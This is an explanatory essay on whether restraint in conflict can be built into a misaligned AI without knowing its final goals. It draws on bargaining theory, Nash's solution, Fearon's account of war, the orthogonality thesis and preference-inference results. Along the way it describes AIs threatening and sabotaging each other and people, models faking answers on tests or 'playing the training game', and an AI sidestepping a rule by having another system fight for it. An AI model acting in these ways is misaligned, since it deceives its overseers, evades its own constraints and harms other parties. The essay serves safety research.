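# Can restraint in conflict be added to an AI without knowing its final goals?

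## The claim that restraint can be added to any AI, and where it comes from

Cooperative AI studies how AI systems, and the people who rely on them, can find arrangements that leave all of them better off. Part of the field deals with conflict between powerful AI systems, in which they threaten or attack each other although they could have settled. Some researchers hope that developers could make an AI restrained in conflict even after failing to give it the goals they intended, and perhaps without knowing what its goals are. Others think that how an agent bargains follows from what it wants and believes, so developers can't add restraint separately.

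### Two agents and 100 units of computing capacity

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, both claim the same 100 units of computing capacity. They can agree on a split or fight, say by sabotaging each other's systems, with the winner taking everything. Each has an even chance of winning, and each loses the equivalent of 20 units by fighting, whatever the result. If both agents want as much capacity as possible, a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units to each. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no settlement, which here is 30 for A and 30 for B. An even split would give each agent 50, so the fight is a costly conflict, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some available settlement.

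The arithmetic comes from a standard model of war, which Clifton (2020) applied to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. In his version, two countries dispute a territory that they can't divide. If they agree on the odds of victory, they can still avoid the losses of war by drawing lots with those odds. A and B could likewise toss a coin for all 100 units, giving each an expected 50.

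A threatens B when it announces that it will harm B unless B complies, even though carrying out the threat would also leave A worse off. For example, A could announce that it will fight unless B leaves it 65 units. If B believes this, B does best to give in, because 35 units are better than the 30 it would get from a fight. But if B refuses and an even split is still available, A gets 50 by dropping the threat and 30 by carrying it out, so B has good reason to expect a bluff. The threat works only if A has made a credible commitment, meaning that A has bound its future action in a way B can verify. Clifton worries that because each side gains by committing first, both could commit at the same moment to fight for 65 units, and they would then fight.

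The agents would usually want capacity as a means to something else, though the example so far has treated it as the thing they want. An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake. A might want capacity to prove theorems or to run a paperclip factory. A misaligned AI is one whose final goals differ from those its developers intended. A bargaining disposition is a stable tendency in how an agent makes demands, concedes, threatens and responds to threats. Restraint covers the dispositions that reduce the losses from conflict. A shows restraint if, for instance, it never commits to fight over 65 units, or if it drops the threat when B refuses.

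### The strong claim and the objection to it

The strongest form of the hope is that developers can specify restraint, install it in any AI and keep it in place without knowing or changing the AI's final goals. Engineers who don't know whether agent A's goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips could still ensure that A does not threaten agent B, now or later.

The objection is clearest when only A's goal changes. Suppose A's project needs all 100 units and anything less is useless to it. An even split is now worth nothing to A, while a fight is still worth 30. The rule "offer half and accept half", which looked like restraint under the earlier goal, would leave A with nothing it wants. The coin toss would suit A well, but a designer would have to know something about A's goal to see that. Beliefs matter in the same way. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 90 percent, each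 expects 70 units from a fight, and no division of 100 units gives both of them 70. Fighting then looks best to both, even if neither has an aggressive tendency that a designer could remove.

Bargaining theory gives this view some support. Clifton starts from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account, in which rational states go to war because they have private information about their strength and reason to misrepresent it, because they cannot commit to the terms of a peace, or because they dispute something they cannot divide. The list does not include a separate taste for fighting, but Fearon set out to explain war between rational agents, so the omission proves little about other kinds of agents. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, people typically reject unfair offers at their own expense. Clifton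 suggests that AI systems trained among other agents might pick up similar humanlike habits. If they do, some of their conflict behavior would come from habit rather than calculation, and it is far more plausible that a habit could be trained away without knowing the agent's goals.

### Why restraint matters if alignment fails

Much of the interest in the question comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) from advanced AI. It is concerned with how bad a failure would be as well as how likely. If a misaligned A takes all 100 units of capacity and makes paperclips, its developers lose that capacity. The result could be much worse if A and B instead threaten each other's creators with what those people most want to prevent, and then carry out the threats.

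Lukas Gloor made the general case early, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016). He argued that futures in which humanity loses control of AI may differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and that avoiding the worst of them "might be much easier" than getting everything right. He called measures of this kind "fail-safe". Tobias Baumann took up the idea in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* and made conflict an explicit part of it. He wrote that a safe system would give others no reason to extort it by creating suffering, and would not make illegitimate threats, or at least would not carry them out.

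Baumann thought it plausible that preventing specific bad outcomes is "somewhat more tractable" than alignment because the aim is less ambitious, but he left the size of the difference open. He also raised the possibility that would most weaken the strong claim, which is that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI behaves. In that case, guaranteeing restraint would be about as hard as guaranteeing good goals. Gloor became less enthusiastic about his own proposals. In a comment under Baumann's essay, he called most of the 2016 ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the best alignment approaches, and said he would rather see research on bargaining and threats.

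### Cooperation with the goals held fixed

None of the research agendas that followed makes the strong claim. They differ in what they recommend that developers change.

In his January 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton looked for peaceful bargaining strategies, meaning strategies that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that lead to it. In one sketch, which closely fits the example, A commits to fight only if B rejects a particular split of the prize, rather than committing to fight unless B surrenders it. The split is chosen so that both sides expect more from it than from a contest of threats. A agrees to this because it serves A's goal, whatever that is, so nobody has to install a disposition that conflicts with the goal. But somebody must know how much each outcome is worth to each side. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle because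 it fails if the agents use different rules for picking the split or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

He wrote that he was not confident that AI systems would use such mechanisms by default. Human overseers may dictate the bargaining and do it badly, training may instill humanlike habits, and even rational agents may settle on incompatible ways of cooperating. Early engineering choices, such as how transparent the systems are to one another, may also decide which mechanisms are available later.

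Clifton's agenda treats misaligned AI mainly as a set of open questions: whether misalignment would be a near miss or an extreme departure from human goals, whether aligned systems could cooperate with misaligned ones, and what kinds of cooperation failure each case would bring. He later suggests that getting an AI to handle problems of decision theory correctly may matter even more than giving it the correct goals. (An agent's decision theory is, roughly, its way of working out what depends on its choices.) His point is about the stakes, since AI systems might be able to coordinate with vast numbers of distant agents whom they cannot affect causally. He does not claim that developers could set the decision theory without knowing the goals, though the remark can sound like the strong claim when read alone.

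In December of the same year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) defined the scope of the wider field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They wrote that cooperative AI "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given", and that making an AI's preferences match human intentions falls largely outside the field. They distinguish "vertical" problems, between a human principal and the machine that serves it, from "horizontal" problems, among several parties whose preferences all count, and the field focuses mainly on the horizontal ones.

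Research that holds an agent's preferences fixed can still depend on knowing them. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding other agents, including their incentives, first among the capabilities that cooperation requires. A capability also serves whatever goal the agent already has. If A learns to make commitments that B can verify, it can use them to promise an even split or to back its demand for 65 units. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones. Research of this kind can help agents avoid a costly conflict if they want to, but it doesn't restrain an agent that profits from threats.

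### Changing a misaligned AI's preferences

By 2022 researchers on AI conflict had worked out two conditions that must both hold for technical work on the subject to make a difference beyond ordinary alignment and capabilities research. The first is that capable AIs would at least sometimes end up in materially costly conflicts, either because they do not mind the conflict, so that no settlement exists which all of them prefer, or because they mind it but cannot avoid it. The second is that alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing conflict. It is insufficient if AIs that sincerely try to do what their overseers want can still blunder into fights that those overseers would reject on reflection, for example by locking in a bad commitment early. It is unnecessary if developers can lower the risk of conflict in an AI even though alignment has failed.

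Only the last possibility bears on restraint in a misaligned AI, and it is much weaker than the strong claim because it requires an intervention that works on some misaligned systems, rather than one that works whatever the goals are. The researchers who set out the condition also thought it difficult to steer a misaligned AI's conflict behavior in any particular direction. They put more hope in coarse changes to the AI's goals, such as preventing spite (a desire to harm others as an end in itself), than in fine control over how it bargains, such as a bias toward caution about commitments. A modular add-on would do nearly the opposite, adjusting the bargaining and leaving the final goals alone.

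Not knowing the goal still matters in their argument. Suppose developers train A and B together and keep whichever scores higher. Lowering B's score helps A as much as raising its own. A may acquire a goal that no one can predict, some proxy for its score such as its graders' approval or a count of finished tasks. An observer can still predict that training will favor a tendency to harm whatever serves as the proxy for B's score. If the developers stop rewarding the agents competitively, that pressure disappears, whichever proxy A has acquired. Similarly, an observer of human evolution could hardly have foreseen exactly what people would care about, but might well have foreseen that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

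The argument applies only early in training, before the AI starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well because it knows what its trainers reward, while pursuing some other goal. Ill will toward one opponent's score must also spread to opponents in general before it matters much outside training. Even where the argument succeeds, it removes only one motive for conflict. Without spite, A would still demand 65 units under threat if it expected B to give in.

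### Which properties of a misaligned AI are easy to influence?

In *Project Ideas* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden treats the matter as a backup plan. He asks which properties people would prefer misaligned AIs to have if they seize power anyway, and which of those properties anyone could realistically have affected. His candidates include the decision theory an AI uses, the absence of spite, and a tendency to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. At least the last two concern what the AI wants, so Finnveden too is mostly proposing to change part of a goal system while the rest remains wrong.

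Finnveden also gives a reason to expect that some properties of an AI can be influenced even if alignment cannot be achieved. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, may be an unnatural property that training rarely produces, but spite would not necessarily be as hard to influence. He argues that something as intricate as human values will never turn up without a highly targeted search, whereas a lack of spite is simple enough that it could plausibly be common under some training schemes. He therefore proposes to study how training data, prompts and methods shape the "personalities" of language models, and to look for properties that are "easily-influenceable".

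He leaves open whether restraint is among them. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) only in situations they can present to it, but the situations that matter are strange future ones in which people no longer have full control. Fine-tuning may produce a "shallow" fix that covers only the cases developers can test. As a fallback, they could train several models under different conditions, test them all and deploy the best. Forethought calls this "a real hail-mary effort", partly because the models might recognize the test and fake their answers.

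The wording closest to the strong claim comes from a more recent paper, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). They write that it may be unrealistic to assume that people can always adjust agents' objectives, but that it "may be feasible to try to reduce conflict-conducive dispositions", such as vengefulness and a bias toward zero-sum thinking, by acting on the training process or the human-generated data used in it. This separates dispositions from objectives, but the claim is hedged twice. The obstacle they describe is also limited control over agents' goals rather than ignorance of them, because self-interested companies build their agents independently and an outsider cannot count on changing what those agents pursue. The successes they cite come from simpler learning agents in social dilemmas, where selfish incentives diverge from the collective good.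 Motivations such as an aversion to inequality improved cooperation in those cases, but adding such motivations also changes what the agents care about.

Work at the Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved toward measurement. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes identifying properties that would "robustly" make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks, then testing existing systems for them. The charity's current research on language models treats traits such as spitefulness and punitiveness as parts of personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together. This makes it harder to assume that developers could change one trait without changing the others. In its review of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) warned that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and said it still has to check whether interventions, including its own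 persona work, could make things worse.

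## Four things "modular" can mean

The worry that traits come in bundles is a worry about training. Someone could share it and still accept that a restrained AI with any given goal is possible. The strong claim, on which restraint is a modular add-on, combines four separate claims:

1. Compatibility: for almost any final goal, there could be an agent that has the goal and is also restrained.
2. Specification: without knowing an agent's goal, developers can write one description of restraint that fits whatever the goal turns out to be.
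3. Installation: developers can give an agent the disposition they described and leave its final goal as it was.
4. Persistence: the agent keeps the disposition after working out what it costs, even if it could remove it.

Each of these could be true while the next is false. For example, restraint could be compatible with every goal but take a different form for each, such as an even split if A wants as much capacity as possible and a coin toss if A needs all 100 units. A single rule written by someone who doesn't know A's goal might not suit both.

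A rule such as "never carry out a threat" doesn't refer to any goal, so developers could at least write it down without knowing A's goals. Training A to follow it is harder. If they reward A whenever it backs down in a dispute, A might learn the rule, but it might also stop caring much about capacity or start to want its trainers' approval. Even if A learns the rule without these side effects, it may later notice that the rule reduces its capacity and delete the rule.

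The claims don't strictly build on one another, though. Developers might use examples to install a disposition nobody can define, and an AI might keep a restraint it picked up by accident.

Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. This doesn't show that every agent would adopt the changes and stick to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on these improvements warns that nothing guarantees their adoption, since AIs or the people overseeing them might lock in incompatible commitments. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) got language models to respond to a harmless threat as they would to a harmful one. They measured the responses and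 the side effects, which provides evidence about installation but not about persistence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* suggests that developers might prevent spite through coarse changes to training. Success would help with conflict but wouldn't be evidence for installation, because the changes would work by altering the goal.

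### Compatibility and the orthogonality thesis

Compatibility resembles a much better-known claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

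Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a clever system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* likewise excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Compatibility needs a similar exception for goals that refer to conflict. If A's final goal were to carry out threats, A could be restrained only if something kept it from ever acting on that goal. But Bostrom notes that an agent may not count as having a motivation unless that motivation is connected to its decisions.

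The orthogonality thesis also doesn't establish compatibility, because it concerns how goals combine with intelligence, not with dispositions. Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, makes restraint look harder. This is the claim that some means are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. If making threats is one of those means, an intelligent A has a reason to threaten B whether its goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems. A can still be restrained, but only if something outweighs or blocks that reason.

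Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal, some possible intelligent agent pursues it. The strong form is that this agent need not be more complicated or defective than its goal requires. The strong form doesn't carry over easily to restraint, because an AI that wants paperclips and passes up profitable threats needs something besides the paperclip goal and good judgment.

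Even if developers knew that restraint was compatible with any final goal, they couldn't infer from this what training will produce. Suppose training starts with 1,000 candidate agents. Half want paperclips and half want theorems, and within each half 250 are restrained and 250 make threats and carry them out. All four combinations are therefore possible. But if the trainers keep the 100 agents that end up with the most capacity, and threats usually work, almost all of those kept will be agents that make threats. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky adds that it isn't meant to hold for every architecture or every way of constructing agents.

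Readers often miss this limit. An essay called *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that people move from "an intelligent AI with hostile goals is possible" to "it is likely", and then to "intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated". In the essay's informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the essay admits that the wording may have confused people, but the mistake is easy to recognize.

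The essay also lists ways in which traits could be linked in practice. For example, it may be much harder to build an AI that models social behavior well without giving it some real sense of social responsibility. In that case, building in social skill might also produce some restraint, but this would not make compatibility stronger or weaker.

Critics of orthogonality sometimes make the opposite slip. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This objection is about how intelligence arises, and it doesn't rule out any combination of goals and abilities. It does give some reason to doubt that developers will find the two in separate parts of an AI, although a trained network has a different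 history from an organism.

The same misunderstanding came up over *orthogonality is expensive*, a post that describes the orthogonality thesis as the view that goals and intelligence can be "cleanly factored apart". A commenter replied that the thesis, as they knew it, says only that for any goal there is a possible AI that would pursue it, which is Bostrom's version. But adding restraint to a misaligned AI requires roughly the clean factoring the post describes, so anyone who hopes to do this has to argue for that factoring separately.

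### Three agents that never carry out a threat

In a variant of the earlier example, B has again refused A's demand for 65 units, and A gets 50 by splitting evenly or 30 by fighting. But now four other agents are watching, and A will later have a similar dispute with each of them. If A fights, each will give in and leave it 65 units. If A backs down, it will split evenly with each of them. Fighting is worth 30 + 4 × 65 = 290 units in total, and backing down is worth 50 + 4 × 50 = 250, so an A that wanted only capacity and understood the situation would fight.

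Now take three versions of A, all of which back down.

- The rule version wants only capacity and knows that fighting would bring it 40 more units, but a rule forbids it to carry out a threat.
- The value version knows the same facts and also wants capacity, but it dislikes carrying out a threat as much as losing 60 units. It scores fighting at 290 − 60 = 230.
- The belief version wants only capacity and has no rule, but it wrongly believes that carrying out a threat never wins anything later. It scores fighting at 30 + 4 × 50 = 230.

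Anyone watching this dispute would see the same conduct from all three, but their conduct would differ if the situation changed. For example, another system, C, might offer to sabotage B on A's behalf at no charge. A might read the records of earlier disputes and find that agents who fought got better terms afterward, or it might expect six later disputes instead of four. The table shows each change separately, and it splits the value version in two because "dislikes carrying out threats" is ambiguous.

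| Version of A | C offers to fight for A | A learns that fighting pays | Six later disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against carrying out threats | Lets C fight | Backs down | Backs down |
| Dislikes doing it itself | Lets C fight | Backs down | Fights |
| Dislikes its happening at all | Turns C down | Backs down | Fights |
| Believes it never pays | Turns C down | Fights | Backs down |

The rule covers only A's own acts, so the rule version hands the job to C and collects the extra 40 units. Developers could extend the rule to anything A causes another system to do, but then they would have to decide what counts as causing, such as whether A breaks the rule if it only sells C the tools for sabotage.

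The value version already accounted for the fact that fighting pays, so the records don't change its choice, but higher stakes do. With n later disputes, fighting brings A 15n − 20 more units than backing down, which passes 60 when n reaches six. If A's dislike applies to any threat being carried out, A will also do things nobody asked for, such as giving up as many as 60 units to stop C from carrying out a threat against B in a quarrel where A has no stake.

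The belief version turns C down because it believes fighting is wasteful no matter who does it. After reading the records, it fights, even though its goal hasn't changed.

The rule and belief versions both leave A's final goal alone, but the belief version is restrained only by a mistaken belief, which a capable A could well correct. The value version has a second final goal, so its restraint isn't strictly a modular add-on, but it may be the most likely to last. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its present final goals, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them. He says explicitly that this argument covers only final goals, so it doesn't give A a reason to protect a rule or a belief.

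### What watching an agent can't settle

The table separates the versions only if we assume that each A reasons competently from what it wants and believes. Without some assumption of that kind, an observer can't tell which version A is by watching it, no matter how many situations they try. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this sort in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior, in the case where the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

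Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three objects. The policy, π, lists what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair of planner and reward function fits the agent if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so the observer can't learn anything more by watching the agent.

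Even then, some planner fits every reward function. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. They go on to build three extreme pairs that fit any agent. For an A that always backs down, they come to this:

- A wants nothing at all, and its planner simply produces the behavior.
- A wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever action A takes and 0 to every other, and its planner picks the action with the highest score.
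- A wants the opposite of everything it does, and its planner always picks the worst action. On this account A would love to carry out its threats and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't single out a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three extreme pairs add only a few short operations to the policy, which puts them close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also gives another pair that fits and is about equally simple. They argue less formally that a sensible account of a person is longer than the extreme ones, because it has to record the size of every bias.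 The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which they don't fully define. They wrote about people, but the construction works for any policy, including an AI's.

An observer needs outside assumptions to determine the split. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

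*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the stronger assumptions that economists make. They assume that an agent maximizes its expected reward, but even then its behavior doesn't determine both its rewards and its beliefs. To address this, they can assume that the agent's beliefs match the true odds and that the observer already knows the reward for one action in each situation. Alternatively, they can assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. For example, researchers estimated what professional tennis players believe about where to serve by assuming that a server wants to win the game. If an observer could likewise assume that A wants only capacity, that would rule out the value version, and the records of earlier disputes would distinguish the other two.

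These assumptions have to be right. Rawat and Rust show that different reward functions can fit an agent's past behavior equally well but predict different behavior when the odds change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far an agent can depart from each standard model of behavior before the inference goes wrong.

Looking inside the agent may help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Developers can inspect an AI's internals, though they would still have to establish that a component that looks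 like an estimate of the cards, or a rule against threats, really is one.

Because of this result, an observer can't infer from behavior alone that developers have added restraint and left the goal untouched. If A starts backing down after training, its goal may have changed, or its way of deciding may have, and the observer needs further assumptions to tell which. For the same reason, critics of modularity can't use A's behavior alone to prove that the goal did change. The result doesn't prove that an agent's goal and its restraint are the same thing, and in the rule version they are separate by construction.

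### The swap test

Developers can intervene as well as observe. If restraint works independently of the goal, they should be able to keep whatever produces the restraint, replace the goal, and find that the agent still behaves with restraint in disputes. In the simplest case, they would attach the same rule to four versions of A: one that wants paperclips, one that wants theorems, one that needs all 100 units and one that wants B to suffer. They would then put each version through the same disputes, including some where A would gain by fighting, some where C offers to help and some where A can learn from old records.

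The test needs a comparison group with the same goals but no rule. If A's project takes only 40 units, A will accept an even split even without the rule, so its good conduct doesn't show whether the rule works. The test should also measure how much the parties lose through conflict, not only whether A obeys the rule's wording, because the rule version would get a perfect score for obedience while C sabotaged B.

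In the belief version, whether A stays restrained depends on its new goal. If A wants capacity, its belief that fighting wins no later concessions holds it back. But if A wants B to suffer, fighting is worthwhile for its own sake, and the same belief no longer restrains A.

The value version has a problem before the test starts. Its dislike of carrying out threats was worth 60 units of capacity, but if the new goal is to prove theorems, that number doesn't tell us how many theorems the dislike should be worth. Somebody has to choose a new exchange rate, and to choose one high enough to affect the AI's choices, they need to know roughly how much a fight could advance the new goal. So the disposition can't stay fixed while the goal changes.

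The result would favor modularity if the same component reduced losses from conflict across very different goals without changing how the agents pursued those goals outside conflict. It would count against specification if developers had to rewrite the component for each goal. It would count against installation if the theorem-proving A began to neglect theorems even when no one was in dispute with it. A mixed result is possible, and perhaps more likely. If the component worked for every goal except spiteful ones, developers would only need to know whether a misaligned AI's goal was spiteful. That result would be much weaker than the strong claim but could still be useful.

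If one design failed the test, compatibility could still hold, since another design might pass. Passing would establish persistence only if the agents could have removed the component and had a reason to.

The test is also hard to run on the systems that matter most. Developers have no established way to replace a language model's final goal and leave everything else in place. They can write different goals into its instructions, but a model that makes paperclips because a user told it to may be treating paperclips as a means to following instructions, in which case its final goal hasn't changed. They can also train separate models toward different goals and then give each one the same extra training in restraint. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the developers have to assume that the models ended up with the intended goals. Even if every model passed, the test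 would cover only the goals the developers thought to try, and a misaligned AI may have a different one.

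## How goals, risk attitudes and beliefs enter a fixed bargaining rule

An agent's goal is much easier to change on paper than in a trained model. If A and B settle their disputes by a fixed formula, we can change what A wants, or how A rates its chances in a fight, and work out whether the two still reach a deal. The best-known formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). This formula is also the best formal argument that bargaining can be separated from final goals.

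### Unrelated goals, same split

Nash's rule takes two inputs. One is the utility of every possible settlement to each agent, where utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Gambles have utilities too, so an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 5. The other input is the disagreement point, which for A and B is the fight. Among the settlements that both agents prefer to disagreement, the rule selects the one that makes this product largest:

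(A's utility − A's utility from disagreement) × (B's utility − B's utility from disagreement)

Say A can prove 3 theorems with each unit of computing capacity and B can make 1,000 paperclips. They dispute 100 units, and a fight is worth 30 units to each, which means 90 theorems to A and 30,000 paperclips to B. If A gets x units, the product is

(3x − 90) × (1,000 × (100 − x) − 30,000) = 3,000 × (x − 30) × (70 − x)

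and it peaks at x = 50. Now replace them with an A that designs 2 proteins per unit and a B that renders 7 minutes of film. The 3,000 becomes 14, but the rest of the expression is unchanged and the agents still split the capacity evenly. An engineer could predict this without knowing either agent's goal, provided that each agent values every unit as much as the last.

Unlike "offer half and accept half", Nash's rule works for the A that needs all 100 units. Nash counts gambles as possible settlements, and here the rule selects a coin toss for the whole amount. A supplies its own utilities, so the designer doesn't need to know which A will use the rule.

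Nash derived the rule from four conditions on a reasonable settlement:

- No other available settlement is better for both agents.
- If the agents' positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
- Measuring an agent's utility in different units changes nothing.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

He proved that only the product rule meets all four. He first chose units in which the settlement with the largest product is worth 1 to each agent. No available settlement can then be worth more than 2 in total, because some gamble between it and the (1, 1) settlement would have a product greater than 1. He then enlarged the set of options to a symmetric one in which no total exceeds 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from this larger set. Under the fourth, removing the extra options doesn't change the answer, so (1, 1) is also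 the answer to the original problem.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would not change the trade, and the calculation does not depend on why Bill wants a pen.

### What Nash assumed away

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. The rule therefore works for any goal, but only once both sides know how well each settlement serves that goal.

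He also limited the 1950 paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. That excludes threats, which are most of what restraint is about. A and B can sabotage each other, so they partly choose the disagreement point. Suppose A prepares sabotage that would leave A with 20 units and B with nothing after a fight, and credibly commits to using it if talks fail. The product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), which peaks at x = 60. Under the formula, A gains 10 units by making the fight worse for both of them. If both agents follow the rule, they will still avoid the fight, but each has a reason to prepare threats beforehand.

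The economist John Roemer had a different objection, that utilities leave out facts a good settlement should depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates this with a prize that two people can't divide. In one case, whoever wins gets a dollar. In the other, the first person would get one dollar and the second would get ten. Nash's rule gives each person an equal chance of winning in both cases, because rescaling the second person's utilities makes the cases identical.

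Roemer also restated Nash's conditions, in *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (online 2016), for rules that can consider the actual alternatives as well as their utilities. He found that the conditions then hardly restrict the outcome. Nash's proof had relied heavily on an extra assumption, called welfarism, that two disputes with the same utilities must have the same settlement. Roemer's earlier *Axiomatic bargaining theory on economic environments* (1988) had argued that the usual conditions are stronger than the economic intuitions behind them justify.

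de Clippel (2015) replied that a straightforward adaptation of Nash's conditions does single out his rule, in a natural economic setting with lotteries and without assuming welfarism. So the formal result depends on how one translates the conditions. But even if de Clippel's translation is the right one, Nash's rule still gives the same answer to any two disputes with the same utilities. In one, A and B might be dividing spare capacity. In the other, A might be demanding payment for leaving B's archives alone. A designer who wants A to behave differently in the second dispute has to add something to the rule about what A is doing, since the utilities don't contain it.

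### The goal sets the share

The even split depended on each agent valuing every unit equally. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, two such agents get 50 units each. Now suppose A's utility is the square root of its share, x. A is then risk-averse in resources: 100 units are worth 10 to it and 25 units are worth 5, so it is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100. The product of the agents' utilities is √x × (100 − x), which is about 354 at an even split and reaches its maximum of about 385 at x = 33.3. The same rule therefore now gives A about 33 units and B about 67.

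A loses 17 units because it has less to gain from the later units, which can be true without a separate attitude to risk. If A must quadruple its capacity to double the number of theorems it proves, and it wants to prove as many as possible on average, it will behave exactly like the square-root agent. A different goal would change the share again. For example, if A's project could use only 40 units, A would get 40.

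So A's goal determines how much it receives. This alone doesn't endanger peace, but it gives A a motive to lie about its goal. If the square-root A could pass for an agent that values every unit equally, it would get 50 units instead of 33.

Risk aversion also changes what A will accept to avoid a fight. Suppose the fight destroys 40 of the 100 units and the winner takes the other 60. Each side expects 30 units on average, as before. With its square-root utility, A values that gamble the same as 15 units for certain, so it would accept any offer above 15, whereas an agent that values every unit equally would hold out for 30. Nash's rule would then give A about 40 units. That is less than the 50 it would get if it were indifferent to risk, but A's risk aversion gives the agents more possible deals to choose from, which is one reason researchers consider it as a target for training.

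### When both sides expect to win

If A and B are both too confident of winning, for example if each puts its chances at 90 percent, there may be no split that satisfies them both. The model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows how much overconfidence this takes. A fight over 100 units is worth 100p − c to A, where p is A's chance of winning and c is what A loses from the fighting itself, and A should accept any settlement that gives it more than that.

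Suppose agents A and B can either divide 100 units or fight, in which case the winner takes all 100 but each side loses 10 units by fighting. If both put their own chance of winning at 50 percent, each accepts anything above 40, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to a fight. If both put their own chance at 70 percent, each demands more than 60, and no division of 100 units can satisfy them. They then fight, even though each still follows the rule "take any deal that beats a fight".

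A and B can find a deal only if their combined optimism is worth less than what fighting would use up. Their combined optimism is the amount by which their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. If each expects a 70 percent chance of winning, the total is 140 percent, which is 40 points too many. In a dispute over 100 units, those 40 points are worth 40 units, but fighting would use up only 20. If it used up 25 units on each side, A and B could be just as optimistic and still find a deal. The same optimism is therefore more likely to rule out a deal when fighting uses up less.

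Fearon points out that rational opponents should know that there is only one true probability of victory. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 70 percent, at least one of them is wrong, and both can work out that some settlement would be better than fighting, though finding it is difficult. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A's confidence might come from a weakness in B's defenses, which B would repair as soon as A proved it existed.

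Agents that are not fully rational can disagree for additional reasons. Fearon mentions analysts who draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, and leaders who believe their own side's rhetoric. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such disagreement is especially likely between AI systems and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyze evidence in very different ways. He suggests measuring capabilities better and building AI systems that process information more as people do. Clifton imagines a war simulator that both sides trust, which would give them a common estimate of how a war would go. Developers could pursue either idea without knowing an AI's final goals. Goldstein describes his project as a search for institutions that give AIs reason to cooperate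 whatever their goals are, but this changes an AI's circumstances rather than adding a disposition to it.

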